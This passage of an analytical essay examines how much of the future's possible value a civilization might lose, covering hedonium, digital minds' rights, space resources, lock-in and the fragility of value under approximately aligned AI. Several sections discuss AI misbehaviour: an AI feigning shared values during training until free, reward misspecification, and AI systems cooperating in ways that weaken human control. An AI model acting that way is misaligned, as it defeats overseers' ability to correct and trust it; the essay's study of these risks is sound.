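Human experience may be a poor guide to what designed minds could feel. Shulman's *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012) notes that the Sun's output is orders of magnitude greater than the energy that goes into life on Earth, let alone into animals' nervous systems. Efficient computers could simulate nervous systems using much less energy than biological ones need. A designer who cared only about pleasure could also strip the software down to whatever produces the most of it.

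Shulman calls computing hardware optimized for pleasure per unit of energy "hedonium", and hardware optimized for pain "dolorium". Someone who values only pleasure and the absence of pain could then estimate the value of a settled galaxy as:

net pleasure ≈ (energy spent on hedonium × H) − (energy spent on dolorium × D)

H and D are the amounts of pleasure and pain that each unit of energy produces. Human and animal lives don't appear in the formula because Shulman expects them to be negligible by comparison. On this view, a common-sense utopia in every star system would achieve almost none of the possible value.

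Shulman's default guess is that pleasure and pain can be produced equally efficiently. Pain may be stronger than pleasure in animals because a deadly injury reduces reproductive success more than one mating increases it, but a designed mind needn't inherit that imbalance. One commenter objected that pain is easy to cause and pleasure hard to induce, and that a body has far more ways to fail than to be healthy. Shulman replied that evolution linked pain to bodily damage, and a designer could leave out that link. Knutsson (2017) disputes the claim of equal efficiency, but not the claim that designed beings could feel more pleasure and pain than humans can.

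If energy produces pleasure and pain equally efficiently (H equals D), a civilization that spends 6 percent of its energy on hedonium and 1 percent on dolorium achieves 5 percent of the possible value. If pain were ten times as efficient, the civilization would achieve minus 4 percent.

Nobody has measured H or D. Shulman's argument makes it plausible that lives like ours are far from the most efficient source of pleasure, but it can't establish how far. It is also less persuasive to anyone who values friendship or knowledge in its own right. Moorhouse and MacAskill speculate that the best possible friendships and artistic achievements might also far exceed anything we know.

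### Limits on experience and diminishing returns

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy discuss several reasons to doubt that experience varies so widely. Neurons have to pause after firing, which limits how quickly patterns of brain activity can repeat. Strong feelings probably use energy, so evolution may have made them only as strong as they needed to be. Our hearing becomes less sensitive as sounds get louder, and pleasure might work in a similar way. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy reply that a biological limit could still be very high, and that bodies may need spare capacity for rare occasions when many good or bad things happen at once.

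A designed mind might escape the limits of neurons and evolution, but diminishing returns could apply to any kind of mind. Suppose each doubling of the computation behind an experience adds the same amount of pleasure. Extremely intense experiences would then be a poor use of energy. On a linear view, it would be better to run vast numbers of simple, mildly happy minds that each need little energy, and this could still produce far more value per unit of energy than ordinary life. Diminishing returns would reduce the shortfall only if they limited value per unit of energy, not just how good one experience can be.

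Some views set a much lower limit on how good people can feel. The Center for Reducing Suffering describes a view on which nothing feels better than perfect contentment, and notes that some Epicureans thought the greatest possible pleasure was the complete absence of pain. On such a view, the contented people in a common-sense utopia would already feel as good as anyone could. But if only the absence of pain matters, it is hard to see why their society would be better than an empty universe, so this view doesn't fit easily on a scale that puts extinction at 0 and the best future at 1.

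Extra resources could also add less and less value for practical reasons, as they would for a total utilitarian pursuing infinite value. In a footnote to their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill say the same of a civilization that mainly wants to trade with distant civilizations, or with beings who are simulating us, because it would approach the most promising partners first. Wasting most of the stars would then lose less value than a linear view normally implies.

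### How the spread affects Flourishing

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the size of the tail. Suppose that the value V of a surviving civilization's future is lognormal, and that ln V has mean μ and standard deviation σ. The average value is exp(μ + σ²/2). The best feasible future, at the 99.99th percentile, is worth exp(μ + 3.719σ). Dividing the average by the best feasible value gives:

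F = exp(σ²/2 − 3.719σ)

The mean μ cancels, so only the spread matters. A lognormal value is always positive, so this leaves out futures worse than extinction.

| σ | Flourishing | Share of expected value in the best 1% of futures | Share in futures better than the "best feasible" one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7% | 6% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 4% | 9% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 37% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 75% | 24% |
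| 5 | 0.2% | 99.6% | 90% |
| 7 | 22% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 950% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

On a lognormal model, a Flourishing of 5–10 percent corresponds to a σ of roughly 0.7 to 0.9, a fairly mild spread. A future at the 90th percentile would be only about six to eleven times as good as one at the 10th, and the best 1 percent of futures would hold less than a tenth of the expected value. So someone who accepts both the model and the 5–10 percent estimate shouldn't also believe that a few rare futures hold most of the value. Those two beliefs fit together more easily under other distributions, such as one in which a tenth of futures are near-best and the rest are worth almost nothing.

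Nobody knows σ, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think this uncertainty strengthens their case. They argue that being unsure whether value per unit of resources is heavy-tailed is enough to make the distribution we should expect heavy-tailed. They cite the economist Martin Weitzman's 2009 paper on catastrophic climate change as an example of the same effect.

For example, suppose a quantity follows a normal distribution centred on 0, with a standard deviation that is equally likely to be 1 or 3. If the standard deviation is 1, there is practically no chance that the quantity exceeds 8. If it is 3, the chance is about 0.38 percent. The overall chance is therefore about 0.19 percent, eleven times what a single normal distribution with the same variance would give. Almost all the extreme values come from the wider distribution, so even a modest probability that it is the right one fattens the tail.

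The same uncertainty about σ can greatly change Flourishing, but it lowers the estimate much less if the well-informed forecaster whose probabilities fix the best feasible future would know σ. For example, if σ is equally likely to be 1 or 3 and the median future has the same value either way, combining the two distributions gives a Flourishing of about 0.11 percent, even lower than the 0.13 percent for a σ of 3. A forecaster who knew σ would instead report 4 percent if it were 1 and 0.13 percent if it were 3, so we should expect a figure of about 2 percent.

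### When the average exceeds the best feasible future

In the lognormal model, Flourishing falls to a minimum of about 0.1 percent when σ is 3.7. It then rises for the same reason it rose with a hundred independent factors, because a growing share of the average comes from futures above the 99.99th percentile. Once σ passes 7.4, the average future is better than the "best feasible" one, so Flourishing no longer makes sense as a measure of shortfall.

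When σ is 8, half the expected value comes from the very best futures, whose combined probability is less than one in a quadrillion. A real civilization has finite resources, so there is probably a limit to how much good it can do. If value were capped at the 99.99th percentile, so that every future above it were worth exactly 1, Flourishing would fall from 950 percent to about 0.02 percent. When σ is 1, the same cap makes almost no difference.

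The percentile baseline therefore works well only when futures above it add little to the average. In this model, they contribute about 4 percent of the average when σ is 2 and nearly a quarter when σ is 3. For anyone who expects a much wider spread, a physical maximum is a better baseline, even if it is a rough guess, because no future can exceed it.

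## Where a large shortfall could come from

The size of the shortfall depends on what people would get wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that many moral views find something terribly wrong with the world today. People with pro-life views object to the more than 70 million abortions a year, cosmopolitans to the deaths of millions of children from easily preventable diseases, and socialists to extreme inequality. These views can't all be right, but the world falls far short by the standards of each. That is some evidence that a civilization doesn't do well by the correct standard without trying to. The evidence is weaker for a rich civilization, because abundance could prevent many of those child deaths without improving anyone's values.

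Some mistakes would be errors of value, in which a civilization achieves the wrong goals. Others would be failures of process, which could happen even if everyone had the right values.

### Empty galaxies and the wrong population

Like common-sense utopia, staying in our solar system would be an enormous loss on a linear view but perhaps a small one on an easygoing view, and the inhabitants might never notice the loss.

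A civilization that settles the galaxies must still decide how many people should live there. Suppose the same resources could support either a trillion lives with a wellbeing of 100 each or a thousand trillion lives with a wellbeing of 1 each. On the total view, the larger population is ten times as good, so choosing the smaller one loses 90 percent of the value. A critical-level view counts a life as a gain only if its wellbeing is above some positive level, and as a loss if it is below. With a critical level of 2, the smaller population is worth 98 trillion and the larger one is worth minus 1,000 trillion, which is far worse than extinction. People's complaints would not reveal a wrong choice, because everyone in either population would have a life worth living.

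The length of lives matters in a similar way. A digital worker might start up, do one enjoyable task and shut down an hour later. If each extra century adds less value to a life than the one before, the total view could favour many short lives over a few very long ones. On a critical-level view, a life with only an hour of happiness might fall below the level needed to add value, so a galaxy full of such workers could have negative value.

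### Too few rights for digital minds, or too many

If digital minds vastly outnumber people, most of the future's value could depend on how well the digital minds live. Suppose there are 999 digital minds for every human, each capable of as much wellbeing as a human. If every human life is perfect but the digital minds get only 10 percent of the wellbeing they could have, the civilization achieves about 10 percent of the possible value.

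A large shortfall could occur even if digital minds don't suffer. If people own them like ordinary software, the owners may have little reason to make the minds' lives go well. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that it might be wrong in itself to own a being with moral status, even one that enjoys its work, and that shutting such beings down might amount to death on an enormous scale. These losses matter on any view that gives digital minds moral weight.

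Giving digital minds full rights could also be a mistake. If 8,000 digital citizens had the vote and their number doubled every year, they would outnumber 8 billion humans in 20 years. Someone who thinks human values are especially important might see this as the loss of almost everything worthwhile. Someone who cares equally about all minds would not have this objection, provided the new majority governed well and software can have experiences.

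Humans would probably notice that they had lost control, but mistreatment of digital minds would be easier to miss. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill predicts that AI companies will train their systems not to ask for rights, so that the companies can keep owning them.

Companies are already making decisions about how to treat their models. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models that describes questions about Claude's moral status as "deeply uncertain". In February, the company interviewed a retired model, Claude Opus 3, about its preferences and set up a blog for it. In October, it announced a ban on sustained and needless cruelty towards its models. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic bans sustained abuse of Claude AI models*, the ban takes effect on 12 November and doesn't cover ordinary frustration, dark themes in fiction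 or legitimate research. The policy relies mainly on Claude's ability to end conversations, according to the text quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic bans ‘cruel’ behaviour against its Claude AI*.

In *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026), Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that this approach is dangerous. He thinks consciousness probably arises only in living things. He also calls Anthropic's reasoning circular, because the company trains Claude on a document that raises the possibility that Claude has moral status, and may then treat Claude's uncertainty about itself as a sign that it does. He worries most that people may be unable to control a highly capable AI that believes it has rights.

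The point about circularity is good, but it applies equally to a company that trains its models to deny having feelings. Either way, what a model says about itself is poor evidence. The worry about control doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious. Someone could believe AI systems deserve rights and still think it too dangerous to grant them now.

Jeff Sebo, who directs the Center for Mind, Ethics and Policy at New York University, warns that AI rights could let companies gather political and economic power and speed up "human disempowerment", according to *Is AI conscious?* (2026), a bdnews24 summary of BBC reporting. He still supports small precautions such as the cruelty rule, because the chance that AI is conscious is low but not zero and the precautions impose little burden.

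That seems reasonable for a cruelty rule, but such a rule doesn't settle the larger questions of whether anyone may own a digital mind, or whether digital minds should earn wages or vote. In its essay, Forethought says that discussion has focused on consciousness and welfare, and calls for early work on economic and political rights as well.

Other AI systems may also affect how digital minds fare. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested five models in seven settings where AI systems interact. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most likely to support a subordinate model that expressed distress. Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more regard for models from their own family than for others. Cassel and colleagues measured only behaviour, so the results don't show that any model cares about another. They also warn that such regard could make misaligned systems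 more likely to cooperate, so the same behaviour might both protect digital minds and weaken human control.

### The wrong account of a good life

A civilization could also design new minds according to the wrong theory of wellbeing. Hedonists think only conscious experience makes a life go well or badly. Objective-list theorists also count goods such as knowledge and friendship, while preference theorists think wellbeing consists in getting what one wants.

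Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a future full of "happiness machines", minds in constant bliss with no meaningful autonomy or growth. On an objective-list theory, that future might lose almost everything of value. But if only experience matters, a future of friendship, art and achievement might waste most of the resources that could have produced bliss. The inhabitants of either future could be perfectly content, especially if their designers had given them easily satisfied desires.

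The theories mostly agree about how to help people today, but MacAskill argues that this should not reassure us. Theories of wellbeing become popular by fitting our intuitions about familiar cases, so we should expect the popular ones to agree about those cases. They may still disagree widely about unfamiliar cases, just as different curves can pass through the same few points and then go in completely different directions.

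### Who gets the stars

An equal division of the 10²² star systems within reach would give each person alive today more than a trillion. Most people have no use for that many, and if they couldn't easily trade them, many of the systems might stay empty or go to poor uses. If the first to arrive could instead keep whatever they claimed, nearly all of them might belong to a few people who happened to be the most able and willing to grab them.

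Owners who left most of their star systems empty would again cause a huge loss on a linear view and perhaps a small one on an easygoing view. People who received none might still live in luxury on Earth and not feel deprived.

Existing law offers little guidance on who may take resources in space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming territory there, but according to Forethought's essay, it is unclear which private uses of space resources would violate the treaty, and the United States takes a very permissive position on private extraction. MacAskill expects that, by default, whoever seizes these resources will keep them ("seizers keepers"), which he thinks could waste almost all the potential value.

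He suggests that new space laws include a clause requiring international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system or claims resources there. Adding it might be easy now, because hardly anyone in space policy expects settlement of other stars within 10–30 years. But for the same reason, he thinks serious debate may begin only a few years before settlement does. A clause from the 2020s might have little influence by then, especially on a country that could gain enormously by ignoring it.

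### Tolerated suffering

A liberal society might tolerate some suffering out of respect for autonomy. For example, it might let people do whatever they like with the digital minds they create. How much value this would lose depends on how common the suffering is and how much moral weight it has.

In draft work, MacAskill estimates that, given moral uncertainty, bads such as suffering should count about 4–10 times as much as goods such as happiness. Suppose a civilization uses 99 percent of its resources for happy lives and 1 percent for equally intense misery. It achieves 98 percent of the possible value if happiness and suffering count equally, 95 percent if suffering counts 4 times as much, and 89 percent if it counts 10 times as much. If suffering counts 100 times as much, the future is slightly worse than extinction.

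With MacAskill's weights, suffering would have to take up roughly 5–10 percent of all resources to halve the future's value. Suffering could therefore cause a large shortfall if it were common or mattered far more than he thinks. On a bounded view that adds up goods and bads separately, even a tiny amount could be enough. The victims would notice, but the people in power might not care, just as most people now tolerate the misery of tens of billions of farm animals every year.

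### Using resources too soon

A civilization could also lose most of the possible value through impatience. Economists use the term "pure time preference" for caring less about a benefit just because it comes later. MacAskill imagines a policy that makes one year soon after 2100 better by 1 unit, but makes every year worse by half a unit for about a million years starting in 2250. He says someone who discounts each later year by 2 percent would favour this policy.

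With his dates, the impatient view wouldn't accept the policy, because the discounted losses add up to about 1.2 units. But the point holds if the losses begin in 2300. They then add up to only about 0.44 units after discounting, so the impatient view would accept the policy. Without discounting, they come to about 500,000 units.

A large shortfall might come from running computers now instead of waiting until the universe is colder, when the same energy could support more computation. Physicists dispute how much a civilization would gain by waiting. If it would gain a lot, each generation could live in plenty while using up energy that later minds would need, and those minds wouldn't yet exist to object. This wouldn't be a mistake if it is correct to care less about the future, and little would be lost if there is a low limit on how much value is possible.

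Moorhouse and MacAskill also list stranger errors. A few people might live extraordinarily long, enhanced lives while others lived short natural ones, which could be a disaster if inequality is bad in itself. We might also live in a simulation and fail to strike deals with whoever runs it. The simulation case adds little to an estimate of the shortfall because it is hard to give it any sensible probability.

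### Outcomes that no one chose

Competition could lead a civilization to an outcome that nobody wants. Suppose two groups of settlers start out the same size. One puts everything into expansion and grows by 2 percent a year, while the other spends more on living well and grows by 1 percent. After a thousand years, the first group is about 19,000 times as large as the second. Both might prefer a slower expansion, but neither wants to slow down alone, so they could recognize the problem and still be unable to stop it.

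Competition can favour good values. Forethought's essay *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that people with impartial, altruistic views may save more and have more children, and so gain influence over time. But a patient group with misguided values would gain influence in the same way.

A majority could also ban goods that only a minority values. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that 5 percent of resources go to a use a thousand times as valuable as any other. The civilization then achieves about 5.1 percent of the possible value. If the majority finds that use unnatural and bans it, the figure falls to 0.1 percent, although 95 percent of resources go to the same uses as before. The majority would hardly notice the loss, and the minority who did could be outvoted every time. People may also vote to show loyalty to a group rather than to support what they think is best, so a fair count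 doesn't guarantee a good decision.

Early lock-in could cause a large shortfall if someone claims the stars before people work out a good way to divide them. Even well-meaning leaders might then be unable to bring about a mostly-great future.

Better moral reflection could correct a mistake about what is valuable, but it would help much less if settlers were racing to expand. They might already know what would be best and lack only a way to enforce an agreement among themselves.

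### How mistakes could last

If a civilization lasts a billion years, a mistake that lasts a thousand years reduces the total value by about a millionth, unless it uses up something irreplaceable. Most of these errors would therefore cause a large shortfall only if they lasted much longer. There is some historical reason to doubt that they would, because rulers die, their successors disagree with them, and inventions or rivals overturn their plans.

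In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that advanced AI could remove these sources of change. A dominant power could train an AI to enforce a constitution, put it in charge of police and military robots, and store copies of it in many places. If the AI seemed to be drifting from its original goals, the authorities could reload an old copy and compare it with the current one. This assumes the AI had the intended goals in the first place, which would be in doubt if alignment were only approximate.

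Longer lives could have a similar effect. If leaders never aged, they could hold power for as long as they avoided accidents and coups. People might also design their successors, whether digital or biological, to share their values. A dictator wouldn't need to spy on citizens he had designed never to rebel. Even without a dictator, each generation could pass on its moral blind spots by making sure the next one agreed with it. And if people could edit their own minds, a religious zealot might make his faith immune to evidence, and others might feel social pressure to do the same with respectable opinions.

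The effects of space settlement might last even if nobody plans for them to. MacAskill estimates that launching small probes to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever reaches them first could keep them indefinitely. He thinks lock-in is quite a bit more likely for space resources than for the rights of digital minds.

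He also suggests that a short period of control could grow into a permanent one, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is secure for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. At that rate, reaching a billion years takes 27 periods. If the government has a 95 percent chance of surviving each period, it has only about a 25 percent chance of lasting that long. If the risk starts at 5 percent but halves every period, the chance is about 90 percent. So the argument works only if leaders become steadily more secure, as well as staying in power for longer.

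Nobody can test these predictions yet. Holden Karnofsky, who finds lock-in plausible, admitted on his blog Cold Takes that his earlier main discussion of it was "pretty hand-wavy". MacAskill draws on a more detailed paper by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, but that paper is also about technology that doesn't exist.

### Lasting effects that nobody can predict

Even if an event would affect the future for a billion years, we may not know whether it would be good. Immortality, for example, could keep a tyrant in power forever, but it could also give people enough time to learn from their mistakes and become much wiser.

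In Forethought's essay, MacAskill looks for events that meet three conditions: they could easily have gone another way, their effects would last for a meaningful fraction of civilization's lifetime, and they would predictably change the expected value of the future. The mechanisms he describes mostly support the first two conditions. The third needs a separate argument for each event. He gives one for dictatorship, arguing that people who seize absolute power are more likely than average to be sadistic or narcissistic and can avoid hearing opposing views. He offers no comparable argument about most ways of dividing the stars.

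He thinks that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. For example, suppose the future is equally likely to be worthless or the best feasible one. An event that was equally likely to raise the chance of the best future to 79 percent or lower it to 21 percent would reduce the variance by about a third. But if nobody could predict which way the event would go, the expected value would still be half that of the best feasible future, and trying to bring the event about would achieve nothing on average.

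MacAskill replies that people who work to prevent AI takeover already make this kind of judgment. An AI that displaced humanity would probably build its own civilization, so these people must believe that a human one would be better. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that only extinction has predictable long-run effects, but it doesn't show that we can make finer comparisons, such as whether equal shares of the galaxies would turn out better than an auction.

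The objection mainly concerns what we can do about the shortfall. If lasting mistakes are likely, a surviving civilization should expect to lose much of the possible value, even if we can't foresee which choices will cause them.

### No option is safe on every view

Correcting an error on one moral view can create an error on another. On a linear view that values flourishing lives, leaving most galaxies untouched would waste almost all achievable value. But some environmentalists would see widespread settlement as a catastrophe and want most of the accessible universe to be preserved as nature forever. Some people who care mainly about suffering would also oppose settlement, because suffering could occur on every new world. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that often no option guarantees a great outcome on most reasonable views.

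A remedy for one failure of process can also make another more likely. A strong world government could stop a wasteful race to expand, but could also fall under the control of a small group. Letting minorities use their resources as they please would protect whatever unusual good they prize, but also anyone who wanted to create suffering. A society that tries hard to avoid moral mistakes could come to fear them too much, become meddlesome and paranoid, and lose the openness it needs to improve.

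Dividing the universe between groups with different values would sometimes help. Forethought's essay describes giving the Milky Way to people with common-sense values and all the other galaxies to total utilitarians, so both groups get nearly everything they want. This works because the first group is easy to satisfy. If one group wants every galaxy settled and another wants every galaxy left alone, and each values its goal in proportion to the number of galaxies, an even split gives both only half of what they want. Some people who want the galaxies left alone might consider settling even half of them a disaster.

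Another option is to postpone the decision. Forethought's essay recommends that major new laws and institutions expire after a fixed period, perhaps 20 years, unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson argued that every law should lapse after 19 years. The countries that founded Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network, began with interim agreements and started to negotiate permanent ones five years later. MacAskill thinks temporary rules especially suit AI rights and space resources, because nobody yet knows what the right rules would be.

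Bostrom's reasoning about delay implies that a 20-year ban on settling other stars would sacrifice very little value. But someone who thinks the stars should stay empty forever would see settlement as a catastrophe that the ban only delays. And if AI makes people and institutions change much faster, 20 years may be long enough for whoever is in power to decide to make the ban permanent or to exempt themselves from it.

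## When advanced AI is only approximately aligned

A rule that expires after 20 years helps only if people can still change it then. They might not be able to if an AI is already making the important decisions, so the shortfall would also depend on that AI's goals. An AI is approximately aligned if its goals match human values in most respects but not all. This could be true even of an AI that learned from millions of human judgments and behaved well in every test. People have disagreed for years about how much of the future's value such an AI would keep.

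### Leaving out one value

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless whatever shapes it has inherited human values in detail. He thought inheriting most of them wouldn't be enough, because losing any one of several values would ruin everything else.

He gives three examples. An AI might share all our values except our dislike of repetition, and so replay one excellent experience forever. Another might know which feelings people enjoy but not care whether those feelings are about anything real. It could spend eternity feeling that it had helped a friend or made a discovery, without doing either. A third might care about real discoveries but not about experience, so it would keep making them with nobody conscious to enjoy them.

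Yudkowsky doesn't claim that every omission would do this much damage. He would welcome a galaxy of strange beings whose lives he could never understand, but he thinks only a mind that wanted such a galaxy would create it, and that most possible goals lead to something dull, like a universe full of paperclips.

How bad his examples are depends on the moral view. For a hedonist who holds the total view, one perfect experience repeated forever might be the best feasible future, but on MacAskill's Saturation View, where variety matters in itself, the same future would have almost no value. The future without consciousness is the only one of the three that most people would agree is worthless.

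In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith looks for a general argument behind these examples. The closest he finds is "extremal Goodhart", a version of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Two sets of values may agree about all the familiar options. But a powerful AI acting on one set searches far more options, and the one it rates highest may be one on which the two sets disagree. Its high rating would then be no evidence that the option is good by the other set, so we should expect it to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter. Carlsmith doesn't think this argument is conclusive, because someone still has to explain when and why the two sets stop agreeing.

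### Optimizing an incomplete list

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out when it is ruinous to leave something a person values out of an AI's goal. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so raising some attributes eventually means lowering others. The person gives a robot a goal that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot pursues that goal as far as is physically possible.

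They first prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the robot's goal ends up at its minimum. If one were higher, even a robot with no hostility could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that is in its goal.

Whether that is tolerable depends on how bad the minimum is, and the main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss has no limit. The first is that, for any level of utility we choose, changing the world too much in any direction makes it either physically impossible or worse than that level. (Formally, for every level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact, which means closed and bounded.) The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. When both hold, the robot eventually pushes utility below any given level, whatever method it uses and whichever attributes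 we left out.

The paper's own example is less alarming than its theorem. A recommendation system affects four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. Overall utility is their sum, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. A system that optimizes only revenue and engagement first raises utility and then lowers it, ending with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two. That total of 14.1 is 71 percent of the best possible total, which is 20, with 5 of each attribute. The loss stops there because pushing diversity or wellbeing below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them.

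### Two goods and a fixed budget

A smaller example shows how much the outcome depends on the size of the error and on how the goods combine. An AI divides a fixed budget between two goods, say happiness and freedom, which get shares x and y. The true value is √(xy), so an equal split is best. An AI that cares slightly too much about happiness, with the goal x^0.6 × y^0.4, would choose a 60–40 split. The table also shows the results if the true value is √x + √y, where each good has value without the other.

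| Split the AI chooses | Share of maximum kept, value = √(xy) | Share of maximum kept, value = √x + √y |
|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 100% | 100% |
| 60–40 | 98% | 99.5% |
| 80–20 | 80% | 95% |
| 99–1 | 20% | 77% |
| 100–0 | 0% | 71% |

Value hardly changes near the best split, so small errors do little harm. In the middle column, a 55–45 split loses 0.5 percent of the value and a 60–40 split loses 2 percent, so doubling a small error roughly quadruples the loss. Leaving out freedom altogether loses all of the value in the middle column, but less than a third of it in the last one.

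We can also make the loss look infinite without changing which splits are better. The formula ln x + ln y ranks every split exactly as √(xy) does, but it falls without limit as either good runs out. The two formulas imply different choices only when outcomes are uncertain. Someone who uses the logarithmic one would give up almost anything to avoid a tiny chance of a world with practically no freedom. So even if utility can provably become arbitrarily low, we still need to know which gambles people would accept before we can place the outcome between extinction and the best feasible future.

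If value is linear, each unit of a good is worth a fixed amount, so an AI choosing between two goods puts all its resources into the one it rates higher. Even a slight error can therefore redirect everything. If the goods are truly worth 1 and 0.95 per unit and the AI gets the order wrong, it still achieves 95 percent of the possible value. If they are worth 1 and 0.001, it achieves only 0.1 percent, but to make that mistake it would have to misjudge their relative worth by a factor of a thousand. A large loss therefore requires a large error when there are only two goods. But a real AI would choose among vastly more uses of a galaxy, and it would only have to overrate one of them badly to lose most of the value.

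### What makes an error small

Much of the disagreement seems to come from different ideas of what counts as a small error. If the AI's rating of every option is off by at most 1 point on a 100-point scale, the option it rates highest can't be more than 2 points worse than the best one, however hard it searches. At worst, it overrates the option it picks by 1 point and underrates the best by 1.

But an error can also be small on average and enormous in one place. An AI might rate 999,999 designs for a civilization exactly right and give its highest rating to the one remaining design, which is worthless. Testing it on random designs would almost certainly reveal nothing wrong, but if the AI searches all million for the best, it will choose the worthless one.

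*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that however closely we require an AI's goal to match human values, by the paper's measure, some goal that meets the requirement still leads to catastrophe. The proof constructs such a goal by starting with human values and changing them only in a very small region around the worst possible state. The paper concedes that this goal isn't particularly natural, and that the theorem doesn't show how likely training is to produce one like it.

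A more natural mistake would be to value a means as an end. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an AI earns a large reward M each time it reaches its goal, but then has to wait a long time before it can try again. The training reward also mistakenly gives it M/20 for every moment it spends in a state that is useful only as a step towards the goal. If a full trip takes 1,000 moments, pursuing the goal earns about M in that time, while staying in the intermediate state earns 50M. This small error in the reward therefore leads the AI to stay there forever. An AI that slightly valued gathering resources for its own sake might likewise keep accumulating them and never use them.

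Some error is probably unavoidable. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that developers can't fully translate what they want into a formal objective, and that training wouldn't produce a system that perfectly satisfied the objective anyway. They also think nobody can predict how much optimization would make a harmless error ruinous, so they want a limit on how hard general-purpose AI optimizes. Unavoidable error doesn't imply a large loss, since a 60–40 split is also an error. The limit seems sensible while nobody knows where the danger begins, but if value is linear in resources, a permanent limit could sacrifice a great deal of value by leaving most resources unused.

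In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts expects errors closer to the 60–40 kind. She compares values to faces. A child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, and a person writing down human values might forget boredom. Systems that learn from many examples seldom make that kind of mistake, and image generators almost never leave out a nose. Grace finds it plausible that an AI that learned her values as well as it learns faces would carry them out better than she does. She also doesn't know how to describe a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic. An AI that valued satisfaction a little too much relative to joy, for instance, doesn't sound like a disaster to her.

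Her analogy is a good reply to the idea that an AI would omit a value. It works less well against extremal Goodhart, because an image generator produces typical faces, while an AI in charge of the future might look for the best option it can find. A closer comparison would be searching all possible pictures for the one that a system rates as most face-like, which might not look like any face in its training data. Grace also mentions a case in which more examples might not help. An AI could understand that it was in training and pretend to share our values until it was free to act on its own, and its real goals could be almost anything.

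### Are other people any closer?

Grace thinks that human values probably differ somewhat even after a lot of reflection, and that a single person might reach different conclusions depending on how their reflection happened to go. If so, human values cover a range, and letting an AI with goals in that range decide the future would be no worse, in expectation, than letting other people decide it. She accepts that this could still be a huge loss for someone whose own values would lead to a vastly better future than anyone else's.

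Carlsmith asks whether the fragility argument also applies to most humans' values. Several of his friends see nothing wrong with repeating the best experience forever, or with living in a machine that provides it. If they still thought so after reflection, a future built around their values would be nearly worthless by Yudkowsky's standards. Two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of the best pleasure might each consider the other's galaxies wasted. The argument sets no minimum difference between two sets of values, so it could even apply to you before and after reading a moving book.

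Moral systems, like theories of wellbeing, mostly agree about familiar cases and diverge in extreme ones. Carlsmith quotes a passage in which the blogger Scott Alexander makes this point, and *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* (Grace, Young and Hart, 2024) uses the same passage. One of Alexander's extreme cases is a religious future in which everyone sings praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

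Carlsmith argues that anyone who trusts humans with the future but not a slightly misaligned AI needs a further reason. That reason could be that human values converge on reflection because we have similar bodies, brains and upbringings, but he calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He doesn't conclude that nobody else can be trusted with the future, and he thinks plenty of people would create one far better than a future filled with paperclips.

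If small differences between people's values are enough to lose most of the achievable value, a future under human control would also be poor by most people's standards, and slight misalignment would add little to the loss. For example, if humans would achieve 5 percent of the best feasible value and a slightly misaligned AI would achieve 4 percent, the misalignment would account for only one percentage point of the shortfall. If value is less fragile than that, an AI trained on human judgments has some chance of doing about as well as people would. Slight misalignment makes a large difference mainly if people's values are close enough to each other to avoid this loss and the AI's values are just outside that range. This is possible, but showing that it is likely would require evidence about the AI's actual goals as well as the fragility of value.

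Carlsmith suggests that much of the apparent danger depends on assuming that one agent has complete control. People with different values can live together partly because none of them can dictate to everyone else. Having several powerful AIs isn't enough, though, because a fair compromise between one that wants staples and one that wants thumbtacks would produce only staples and thumbtacks. Somebody with good values also needs enough power to protect what they care about. A commenter on his essay objected to the stronger claim that any powerful newcomer with different values makes us worse off, because it would imply that ordinary population growth is bad for everyone already alive.

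### Goals that people can still correct

A faulty goal does much less damage if people can change it. In the earlier example of two goods with a value of √(xy), an AI that pursues only the first good might start from a budget split 20–80, which gives 80 percent of the maximum value. Value rises to 100 percent as the AI moves the budget to 50–50, falls back to 80 percent at 80–20, and eventually reaches zero if no one stops it. People who can stop the AI at 50–50 keep the maximum value, even though its goal is still faulty.

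Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a more general version in which the person gives the robot a new goal at regular intervals, choosing the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use. If the robot doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world too much between updates, every step is an improvement until the most important attributes matter equally. If it can also hold every attribute outside its current goal exactly constant, a suitable series of goals leads to the best possible state. These results depend heavily on their assumptions. If the robot might destroy things for a negligible gain, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. Holding all the other attributes constant is also very hard when nobody can list them. The robot must also let people change its goal.

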